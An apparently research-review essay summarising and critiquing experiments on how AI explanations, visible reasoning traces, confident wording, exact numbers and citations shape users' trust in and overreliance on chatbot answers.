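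Readers' accuracy depended heavily on whether ChatGPT's verdict was right. When it was, as for 78% of the claims, they were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for people without help. When it was wrong, they were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% without help. Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance, but it didn't make them more accurate than the passages did. Some of those arguments were poor. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons on the grounds that it has 14.

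Every one-sided explanation in that study included ChatGPT's verdict, so the results can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of being given an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues separated these effects in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They showed 308 American adults eight yes/no questions each, with replies from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the replies gave the wrong answer, half included a one-paragraph explanation, and half included three links to sources, in every combination. GPT-4o wrote the explanations after the researchers told it which answer to justify, and the links came from the search engine Perplexity. Participants never learned whether an answer was right.

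| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Own confidence, Theta right (1–7) | Own confidence, Theta wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI's answers, right or wrong, and more confident in the answers they submitted. When participants rated how well each reply justified its answer on a seven-point scale, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. About two thirds or more of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question after an answer without an explanation, but only 28% did after an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong.

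The bare wrong answers were more convincing than the bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which makes the experiment a hard test. Across right and wrong answers, people who saw explanations without sources were correct 47.7% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

The benefit of an explanation depends on how often the assistant is right. If p is the share of its answers that are right, readers' expected accuracy is

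$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a_{\text{right}}+(1-p)(1-a_{\text{wrong}})$$

where a_right and a_wrong are the rates of agreement with right and wrong answers. With the rates in the table, adding an explanation to a bare answer improves readers' accuracy whenever p is above about 30%. For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise from 63% to 72%, although readers would catch fewer of its mistakes. Sources alone would beat explanations alone until p reached about 75%. These figures assume that people would treat a better assistant's answers the same way, which is plausible only while nobody tells them how good it is.

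Sources helped even though few people opened them. In each condition with links, between 22% and 28% of participants clicked on one, and 189 of the 308 never clicked at all. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. (The effect of a citation that nobody opens is a separate question.)

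Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations of right answers did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. So some readers noticed, but most still accepted an answer that came with a contradictory explanation. The contradictions were unplanned and affected only three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

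Users may also rely on an explanation instead of checking the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research, with two evidence documents a click away. Participants named the evidence as the most useful information whether or not they saw an explanation, but they used it less often when they had an explanation. They tended to rely on the explanations if they trusted the system more and on the evidence if they trusted it less. The interface always displayed the AI's certainty as a percentage, so the experiment can't show how confident an explanation alone makes an AI seem.

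### More facts in support of the same answer

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied both the amount of evidence in an AI's replies and their tone. They had 304 Americans rate 24 statements, half factual claims and half opinions, on a slider from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI's reply. A sparse reply had one fact and one citation. A detailed reply had at least two facts, two citations and two statistics. Each came in a hedged version, a plain version and an emphatic one with words such as "undoubtedly".

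The researchers measured how far each belief moved towards the AI's position:

$$\text{shift}=a\,(x_{\text{after}}-x_{\text{before}})$$

x is the slider setting, and a is 1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it. Someone who moves from 40 to 65 after the AI calls a claim true has shifted 25 points and switched sides.

Detail added an estimated 3.7 points to the shift and multiplied the odds of switching sides by about 2.4. These estimates compare detailed and sparse replies in the hedged tone, the statistical model's baseline, but the effect of detail didn't vary reliably with tone.

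Plain replies shifted beliefs the most, by 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for emphatic replies and 10.6 for hedged ones. Plain replies also made people more likely to switch sides than hedged ones did, while emphatic replies had no reliable effect on switching. The plain condition used the model's normal tone, so a detailed default answer resembles the most persuasive of the six versions. Rathi and colleagues similarly found that people relied on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones.

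The experiment can't show whether detail misleads people, because the AI was always right about the factual claims. Moving towards the AI's answers could only help, and participants' accuracy on these claims rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Two facts with sources are also better evidence than one, so a larger shift may have been the correct response. Agreement with the AI on opinions rose from 50.0% to 65.2%, but the opinions had no correct answers to compare this with. The detailed replies had more citations, facts and figures, so the experiment can't show which of these changed people's answers.

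### Feeling able to predict the model

An explanation can make people more confident that they understand a model without improving their understanding much. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer a variation on the question. A variation might change "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" Volunteers guessed once without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then again with it.

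With the explanation, volunteers' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but they sometimes made predictions worse. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, plausibly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

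The sample was small, and some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the question twice, because the explanation always came second. Predicting how a model will answer is also different from judging whether its answer is true, so the result doesn't measure readers' estimates directly. Still, it shows that an explanation can raise people's confidence far more than it improves their judgement.

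### Where extra text made no difference

More text doesn't always have an effect. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had 407 people in Britain read an expert recommendation to set aside money for the risks of a fictional flood barrier. Participants then chatted with an assistant, based on GPT-5.4, that argued against the experts. The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, but its tone was either neutral or warm, and in some groups it explained its points with analogies from the participant's job or hobbies.

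The neutral assistant without analogies lowered confidence in the experts by 11.5 points out of 100. With analogies, its answers were about 21 words longer but lowered confidence by only 4.4 points. The researchers suggest the cause may be dilution, in which irrelevant material weakens the relevant arguments. But analogies made the warm assistant's answers longer by the same amount without making it less persuasive, so length can't explain the whole pattern. Answer length also didn't predict persuasion when the researchers added it to their statistical model (β = −.064, p = .38).

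This result is consistent with the Irvine experiment, in which Steyvers and colleagues compared answers of roughly 100 words with answers of nine. In the British study, average answer length in the four groups ranged only from about 98 to 119 words, and the extra words added no new reasons. Together, the two experiments suggest that readers care more about whether an answer gives reasons than about 20 extra words that add none.

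Explanations also don't always change how confident an AI seems. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment on refusals, an AI that gave a reason for not answering didn't seem reliably more confident than one that simply refused. A reason for refusing supports the claim that the AI doesn't know, so there is no answer for the reason to make more convincing.

### Why longer answers convince

Longer answers may convince people because they contain more information, in which case readers are right to be swayed. Length does carry some information when people compare different models. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on legal research, found that models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of about .7). But it attributes this to the models' general ability, since GPT-5.5 had the second-best score with some of the shortest answers, at about 990 words.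 It also found that the additional length was mostly headings, background and undisputed points. Someone who uses a single assistant can't make this comparison and has to judge which of that assistant's answers are right.

Explanations mostly don't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that readers aren't responding to real information. The long explanations in the Irvine experiment left this ability unchanged, and Theta's wrong explanations seemed as well justified as its right ones. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, likewise found that users' trust in answers from AI systems that look up documents doesn't always match the answers' quality.

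Readers may learn more from an explanation's flaws than from its consistency. Theta's explanations were consistent for all 12 right answers and for nine of the 12 wrong ones. A reader who starts out 50% confident that an answer is right and finds no contradiction should therefore move only to 1/(1 + .75), or about 57%. A reader who finds a contradiction should become much more doubtful. Most people raise their confidence too much when they find no contradiction, and many don't lower it when they find one.

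A longer answer may also give readers more to agree with. Each plausible detail seems to support the conclusion, even if it has little bearing on it. This fits a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help, then prompted it further about the same questions. Their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases, though they changed their answers in only three. Some said they felt surer because they had received more information or because ChatGPT had repeated itself. But each added detail could also be wrong. If an explanation makes five independent statements, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 59%.

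Readers may also take length as a sign of effort, although length, like polish, takes a chatbot little effort. No experiment described here tests whether readers think this way. Researchers could test it by showing everyone the same text and varying only how much work readers believe went into it.

Comments from Kim's participants suggest that some of the effect is a penalty for giving no reasons. Twenty-eight people wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one said that "One sentence answers felt incomplete". This reaction fits Grice's maxim of quantity, because listeners would expect a speaker who had good reasons to share them. But Theta's bare answers appeared alongside explained ones, which made the missing reasons conspicuous, and the Irvine participants also saw all three lengths. An experiment that gave some people only short answers and others only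 long ones would show how much of the effect depends on that contrast.

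## Visible reasoning

Many assistants now write out steps before they answer and let users read some of that text. Unlike an explanation added to a finished answer, which only has to make the answer sound right, a reasoning trace seems to show how the system reached its answer and where it changed course, so it ought to help readers judge the answer. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether it does.

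### What users see

A raw trace is everything the model writes before its answer. DeepSeek lets users read the full traces of its R1 model. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati) reproduces one in which R1, given a calculus problem, recalls a shortcut, writes "But wait: Is that property always valid?", derives the shortcut again and then double-checks its chosen option. Raw traces can be very long. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens, or roughly 11,000 words, on mathematical questions.

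OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the raw reasoning trace and show what appears to be a summary. Users may also see an after-the-fact explanation, in which a model argues for an answer it was given, as in the Irvine experiments. Readers can't easily tell the two apart. Some chatbots also display "thinking" that only states an aim, such as being supportive, without reasoning about the question.

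Even a raw trace may not record how the model reached its answer. The trace is output, like the answer itself, and researchers have found that it can omit the factors that determined the answer. Palod and colleagues also cite work in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. (Reasoning can change the model's own confidence too, but the experiments on users measure only what people make of the text.)

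### Wrong answers with and without a trace

To test what a reasoning trace adds, Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants probably couldn't check. They gave high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

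There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, one also saw R1's full trace, and one saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words. The last two groups saw text generated by another model, DeepSeek-V3. One group's text contained only arguments that the answer was right, and the other's contained arguments for and against it.

The researchers measured "false trust", the share of the answers people accepted that were in fact wrong. With p again the share of the assistant's answers that are right, and a_right and a_wrong the rates at which people accept right and wrong ones, it is

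$$\text{false trust}=\frac{(1-p)\,a_{\text{wrong}}}{p\,a_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,a_{\text{wrong}}}$$

The paper reports the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half of the answers were right, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted. With a reasoning trace, for example, people accepted about 55% of wrong answers (.760 × .421/.579).

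| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 5, but not for traces, which raised acceptance by 15 and 2 points respectively. False trust was also lower with a trace than without one, although they describe traces as increasing it. They attribute the high false trust in bare answers to participants' lack of knowledge. That may be correct, but participants in the other groups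 lacked the same knowledge, so traces still compare well with bare answers.

This is weak evidence that traces help. People with a trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so two groups could easily differ by 13 points by chance. The rise for right answers is therefore barely distinguishable from noise, and traces could raise acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points without the study detecting it.

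False trust also depends heavily on how often the assistant is wrong. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust would have been about 7% with a trace and 9% without. A group can also lower its false trust by accepting more right answers without catching more wrong ones, which is roughly what happened with the traces.

Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided arguments and 57% of the traces helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. But DeepSeek-V3 wrote the arguments after R1 had finished, so the arguments could not be a record of how R1 reached its answers.

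People's feeling that they had understood was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct. As with processing fluency, people seem to have treated a trace that was easy to follow as a sign of a correct answer.

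The effect of a trace may depend on what the reader already knows. Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, 47% of judgements were correct with the answer alone and 59% with a trace. Among those who said they knew the solution, the figures were 80% and 64%. The 64% may rest on as few as 11 judgements, so it is only weak evidence that a long trace can lead people to abandon what they know.

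### Arguments for and against an answer

Compared with the answer alone, two-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, each by about seven points. The paper calls them the only format that did both, but summaries of the trace also did, raising acceptance of right answers by about four points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by about one. There were too few judgements for any of these changes to be statistically reliable. Si and colleagues had also found that arguments for both sides reduced overreliance on ChatGPT.

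The R1 calculus example suggests how the method might work. The answer was right, and the case against it listed mistakes a solver could make, such as a sign error, but identified none in the solution. Readers can learn something by comparing the two sides if the case against a wrong answer tends to be more specific, but nobody has tested whether it does.

Two-sided arguments also make people doubt right answers. In the experiment, people who saw two-sided arguments were correct 60% of the time, as often as people who saw a trace. If acceptance rates stayed the same for an assistant that was right 90% of the time, people would be correct 73% of the time with a trace, 66% with two-sided arguments and 60% with the answer alone. Two-sided arguments therefore make most sense when the assistant is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

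### Summaries and full traces on a law-school test

People often use an assistant to work on a problem, not just to judge a finished answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people in the United States ten logical-reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Participants had to consult a chatbot at least once per problem before choosing an answer. The researchers picked problems on which both of the models they used scored five out of ten.

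| | Answer only | Summary of the trace | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Chatbot's answer | visible at once | visible with the summary | behind a button |
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The cleanest comparison is between the summary and the answer alone, since GPT-5 produced both. Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points but did not change performance. Participants who read a summary rated their confidence in the chatbot's answers at 77 out of 100 on average, although the model was right only half the time. The researchers didn't ask the answer-only group for this rating, so it is unclear how much of that confidence came from the summaries.

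The score was about 0.7 problems lower with full traces, but the traces may not be the cause. GPT-5 doesn't show its raw traces, so Fernandes and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that does. The two models solved the same number of problems, but one may give less clear explanations than the other. Participants in this group also had to press a button to see the chatbot's answer, which the researchers intended as a prompt to think first.

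A participant who copied the chatbot every time would have scored 5. The full-trace group scored 5.46, closer to that than any other group, which suggests that its members overruled the chatbot less often or less well. In their comments, 35% of this group described using the model as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. One wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". About a tenth found the traces a burden, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

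No format helped people see which of their own answers were wrong. Their confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of .56 to .59 in all three groups, about the same as in the Irvine experiments. Every group overestimated its score, by 1.7 problems with answers alone, 2.0 with summaries and 2.4 with full traces.

In a statistical model, the overestimation was more strongly associated with how interesting and novel people found the interface than with how much they trusted the AI. Fernandes and colleagues interpret this as a fluency effect, in which people attribute the ease of a pleasant interaction to themselves. But they measured enjoyment and trust after the task, so we can't tell from the data which caused what.

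### Flawed steps and a confident tone

A reasoning trace can help only if readers notice errors in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one image with a short scenario and a model's step-by-step judgement of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted one kind of flaw in most of the reasoning. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar cases.

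Readers reported an error in 69% of cases when one step contradicted another, in 66% when the reasoning included an invented detail, and in only 39% when it skipped a necessary step. They also reported an error in 16% of cases where the reasoning was sound. Readers may overlook skipped steps because people often leave out obvious steps and listeners normally fill them in. Skipped steps were also the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning the researchers examined from six models, affecting roughly 56% to 68% of it.

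Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning by swapping words such as "perhaps" for "likely" or "definitely". Readers reported an error in 50.4% of cases with the hedged version, 47.0% with the neutral one and 40.5% with the confident one. Agreement and trust hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people examine reasoning less closely.

The averages imply that these percentages include responses to sound reasoning, for which "no error" was the correct reply. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, although the paper reports that the effect was strongest for omissions. The result differs from most findings on tone because the confident wording seems to have affected whether people looked for a flaw rather than how much they said they believed.

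People who reported a flaw in flawed reasoning agreed with the verdict less than people who missed it (3.30 against 4.08 on a seven-point scale). Spotting the flaw may have lowered their agreement, or they may have looked for flaws because they already disliked the verdict. The second explanation is especially likely for moral questions, because readers arrive with opinions and can't look up the right answer.

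An explicit statement of certainty had a clearer effect on factual questions. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six questions each, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The chatbot showed its reasoning with each answer. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty ("I feel very certain about how I think about this question"), a sentence expressing hesitation, or no added sentence. People accepted the answer in 96% of trials with the certain sentence, 91% with no added sentence and 84% with the hesitant one. They were also most confident in their own decisions after the certain sentence and least confident after the hesitant one.

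Hesitation had a much smaller negative effect here than in Zhou and colleagues' trivia experiment, where participants saw only the opening words of each reply. Sun's participants saw the answer, the reasons and a question that many could probably answer themselves.

In Sun's study, half of the reasoning was flawed, but the final answer stayed the same. One flawed explanation placed Miami in California, then on the Atlantic, and ended with the correct conclusion that it isn't on the West Coast. People accepted 86% of answers with flawed reasoning and 94% of answers with sound reasoning. Some noticed the conflict between reasoning and answer, and one wrote that it "made me more wary". Wariness is a sensible reaction to bad reasoning, but in this study it led people away from correct answers.

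Sun and colleagues found no significant difference in their results whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a short delay or only on request. But every version made the reasoning available, so the study can't show what reasoning adds to a bare answer.

### Which layout exposes errors

How the steps are laid out also matters, and the layout people like best may not help them most. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 volunteers recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved short arithmetic, logic and general knowledge problems in every format, and the researchers kept only problems where all six answers were right. They then planted a single error in some solutions and asked participants to find the faulty step.

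| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on sound solutions | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| One of several solutions, with a score for their agreement | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

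Participants did best on both tests of error-finding when they read plain step-by-step reasoning, and they said they would rely on it most. The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, led them to miss more real errors and report more errors that weren't there. A plan may make reasoning look orderly without making any step easier to check.

These differences are less reliable than they look. Each participant judged each format only once in this task, so each percentage is based on about 25 judgements, and 7.7% and 19.2% would correspond to two and five false alarms. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could notice a wrong number in one by comparing it with the others, which a user who sees only one trace can't do.

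Interactive layouts may make long traces easier to follow. Felder and colleagues turned raw traces into diagrams that readers could expand step by step. In their study of 18 people, the diagrams helped readers describe the model's strategy more accurately, and with less perceived effort, than the raw text did. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) likewise reports that 125 people performed better with interactive versions of AI solutions to math problems. But Felder and colleagues measured how well readers followed the reasoning, which is a different skill from judging whether its conclusion is true.

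### Thinking time as a sign of effort

A trace also takes time to appear, and people may treat the wait as evidence of care. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) studied 234 people who each described two personal problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about a difficult feeling. For two thirds of them, a panel showed the chatbot "thinking" for five seconds before it gave advice. The panel promised either empathy or expert guidance but showed no work on the problem. The other participants went straight to the advice, and the same prompt generated the advice for everyone.

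Participants commonly described the thinking time as effort. One said that the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence". On a 100-point scale that combined trust with feeling understood, the chatbot that promised expertise averaged 71.6 and the one without a panel averaged 61.7. But ratings of competence didn't differ significantly (5.58 against 5.19 out of 7). The promise sometimes backfired when the advice was basic, and one participant complained that the effort displayed "did not match the outcome".

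The group without a panel had neither the promise nor the five-second display, so Cox and colleagues can't say which of the two raised the ratings. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), which addresses the wait more directly, links slower replies to higher ratings of thoughtfulness. It attributes this to the effort heuristic, people's tendency to judge quality by the effort they think went into something.

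In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), users voted between two AI answers whose delivery varied while their wording stayed the same. Answers that appeared all at once lost more votes than those that unfolded on the screen, and users more often described them as incorrect. Among answers that unfolded, a longer wait had no detectable further benefit. The paper connects this with the labour illusion, an earlier finding that people value a service more when they can see the work behind it. These results suggest that seeing the work matters more to users than how long it takes.

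### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement about traces comes from differences in task difficulty. Participants who saw only R1's answers judged 54% of them correctly, barely better than chance, so even a slightly informative trace could help. People taking the LSAT-style test could solve some problems unaided and outscored the chatbot, so following it could lower their scores. On Sun's easier questions, people accepted more than 90% of answers that included no statement of certainty, so a cue could raise that figure only slightly.

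Readers also differed in what they could check. Anyone can redo the arithmetic in a four-step solution, but the participants lacked the knowledge to find R1's mistake in an exam-level physics problem. Planted errors are probably also easier to find than natural ones, because the reasoning around them is sound. When a model misunderstands a problem at the start, every later step may follow correctly from the misunderstanding. Kim and colleagues found with Theta's explanations that even a visible contradiction isn't enough for many readers to catch an error.

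Park and Lim's participants may have detected errors more often than ordinary users would, because they were asked directly whether the reasoning contained one. Few people ask themselves this when they read a chatbot's reply, and ordinary users can also leave the trace unopened. Most of these studies required people to engage with the text in some way, so they provide little evidence about users who see only a label such as "Thought for 20 seconds" and take it as a sign of care.

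The effect of hiding the answer in the LSAT study is harder to interpret. Making people wait for the answer could encourage them to reason first, but it could also leave them to work out the chatbot's conclusion from a long and confusing trace. The other studies that showed full reasoning put the answer beside it. A fair test would give everyone full traces from the same model and vary only whether the answer was visible from the start.

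## Numbers, citations and formatting

Readers notice an exact figure, a numbered citation or a bold heading at a glance, while a reasoning trace can take minutes to read. Like polished prose, these features take a person some work to produce but take a language model almost none.

### Exact and round numbers

Suppose one assistant gives the distance to the Moon as 384,400 kilometres and another as about 400,000. The answers agree, since 384,400 rounds to 400,000. But the trailing zeros suggest that the first figure was rounded to the nearest hundred, with an error of at most 50 kilometres, and the second to the nearest hundred thousand, with an error of up to 50,000. Under Grice's maxims, a speaker who gives the more precise figure should have the evidence for it.

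A round number reveals less about confidence than an exact one. According to *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, people round when they don't know the exact figure, but also when it doesn't matter or would sound pedantic. Readers can also misjudge what an exact figure describes. For example, the Moon's average distance from Earth is 384,400 kilometres, but its actual distance varies by roughly 40,000 kilometres over a month.

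The psychologists Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested whether listeners take exact numbers as a sign of confidence. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, participants judged people who gave precise answers to factual questions, such as "2,611 miles", to be more confident than people who gave round ones, such as "2,600 miles". In a second experiment, 163 people guessed the prices of products with the help of suggestions such as $63 or $60. When they chose whose advice to take in later rounds, they preferred the more precise advisers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that the effect concerns perceived confidence, not expertise, so a charlatan could exploit it.

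Numbers can also affect how sure readers are of their own beliefs. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, people read statements about how many scientists agree that humans cause climate change. Those whose statement included a number were about 20 points more confident in their own estimate of that agreement than those whose statement didn't. This is unsurprising, because the statements with a number contained the answer.

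More digits don't always make a figure more believable. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011) had 3,422 American adults fill in a mock online calculator that estimated their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. It gave each person a random figure close to 2%, with up to three decimal places, such as 2.1% or 2.133%. People remembered the whole number better than the figures with decimals and found it very slightly more believable, but when they compared two estimates side by side, large majorities called them equally believable.

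These results don't conflict, because a speaker can seem sure without being believed. A person who says "2,611 miles" could have looked it up, but a short questionnaire can hardly determine someone's cancer risk to a thousandth of a percent. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, the precision of an estimate should match the uncertainty of what it predicts, and a speaker who gives an exact forecast of something that can't be calculated loses credibility. Round numbers are also easier to process, according to *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions*, so people may be more likely to believe them.

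Few experiments have varied the exactness of numbers in AI answers. The calculator study comes closest to a test with a machine source, and Wu and colleagues varied statistics only together with citations. Exact numbers may well mislead chatbot users. Like the absence of a hedge, they help users judge an answer only if models use them less often in wrong answers, and DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthday guesses were all exact dates.

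A single number can't always convey both a best estimate and its uncertainty. *confidence confusion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a best estimate of 31.5% that is uncertain by a few points. Writing "31.5%" misleads many readers about the writer's confidence, while "30%" misleads them about the best estimate. Writing "31.5% ± 2.5%" avoids both problems, at least for technical readers. Giving a range also seems to have little effect on trust. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* reports a study of more than 10,000 people in 12 countries, in which a numerical range slightly lowered trust in Covid statistics but not in their source. Saying only that the figure could be higher or lower reduced trust in both.

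### Links that readers seldom open

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on citations in AI answers. In spring 2024, 4,927 American adults saw nine search questions, such as whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. One group saw them as plain AI answers. Another group saw the same text laid out as an ordinary search result and were told that AI hadn't written it. Four more groups saw the AI answers with something added.

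Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. The table shows how each group's ratings differed from those for plain AI answers.

| What participants saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
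|---|---|---|
| AI answer with links to references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with coloured highlighting of certainty | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI answer with the share of users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| AI answer after an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Same text as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |

These effects, measured on a seven-point scale, are small. Links raised trust by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The preference for ordinary search was reliable for sharing, but for trust it disappeared in a stricter statistical check.

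To test whether reference quality mattered, the researchers replaced one link in some answers with a bad one. In five of the seven answers they used, the new link was broken or invalid, and in the other two it led to an irrelevant page. Trust was 0.02 points lower with a bad link, which was not a significant difference, and the data rule out a drop of much more than 0.05 points. People shown links spent about six seconds longer on each page and made roughly one extra click for every three pages, but they showed no sign of noticing the bad links.

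Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". But their experiment left the other links in each answer unchanged, so it shows only that one bad link among others doesn't put readers off, not that they would trust an answer whose references were all invented. If people seldom open links, though, they would have little chance of noticing that all the references were invented.

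In one answer about government policy to fight inflation, Google's system wrongly included measures against deflation, such as higher government spending and lower taxes, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Links still raised trust in this answer significantly, as they did for two of the other eight questions.

Highlighting had a larger effect than links. The researchers coloured statements by hand, using green where a valid reference supported the statement and orange where they had found conflicting evidence online. They told participants that green meant Google had found similar content, and that orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. The colours reflected outside evidence, not the model's probabilities. Each participant saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower for the orange-only answers.

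According to the paper, showing an AI's confidence reduces trust whether that confidence is high or low. But no group saw green alone, so the experiment can't show that signs of high confidence reduce trust. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the published average effect of −0.16 and the difference of 0.34 between versions imply that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points, while the two colours together left it almost unchanged. Trusting an answer less after learning that other sources contradict it is reasonable.

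A made-up approval rating also affected trust. Participants in one group read that a certain percentage of users had found AI information on the topic helpful. The percentage was random, between 65% and 95% for some answers and between 5% and 35% for others. Trust was 0.21 points lower with the low percentages. The table doesn't show this difference because it averages the two.

### Random citations and checked citations

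Most of the links in Li and Aral's experiment were relevant to the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, also tested irrelevant ones. On a website they built, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 10. Each group saw replies with zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared as numbers in brackets, and hovering over a number showed a web address. For some participants, the addresses came from a search on the reply they were reading, while others saw addresses picked at random from searches on earlier participants' replies.

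People trusted replies with citations more than replies without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Replies with random citations got lower ratings than replies with relevant ones. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the main text supports this less clearly. It directly compares random citations with none only for replies whose citations people had checked. Those replies averaged 7.55 and replies without citations averaged 7.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .38).

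Participants checked a citation in only 193 of 1,976 cited replies (about 10%), although 42% of participants did so at least once. They trusted the replies they checked less than the ones they didn't. Ding and colleagues interpret this through the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so checking is a sign of distrust. Checking could also cause distrust, for instance by revealing an irrelevant web address. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants chose what to check.

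Other features of the study make its results less certain. Everyone asked different questions, so some groups' questions may have been easier to answer than others'. Replies with citations took slightly longer to appear because the site had to run a search first, and people can mistake a delay for thoughtfulness. The comparison of zero, one and five citations treated the roughly 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten, so the evidence looks stronger than it is.

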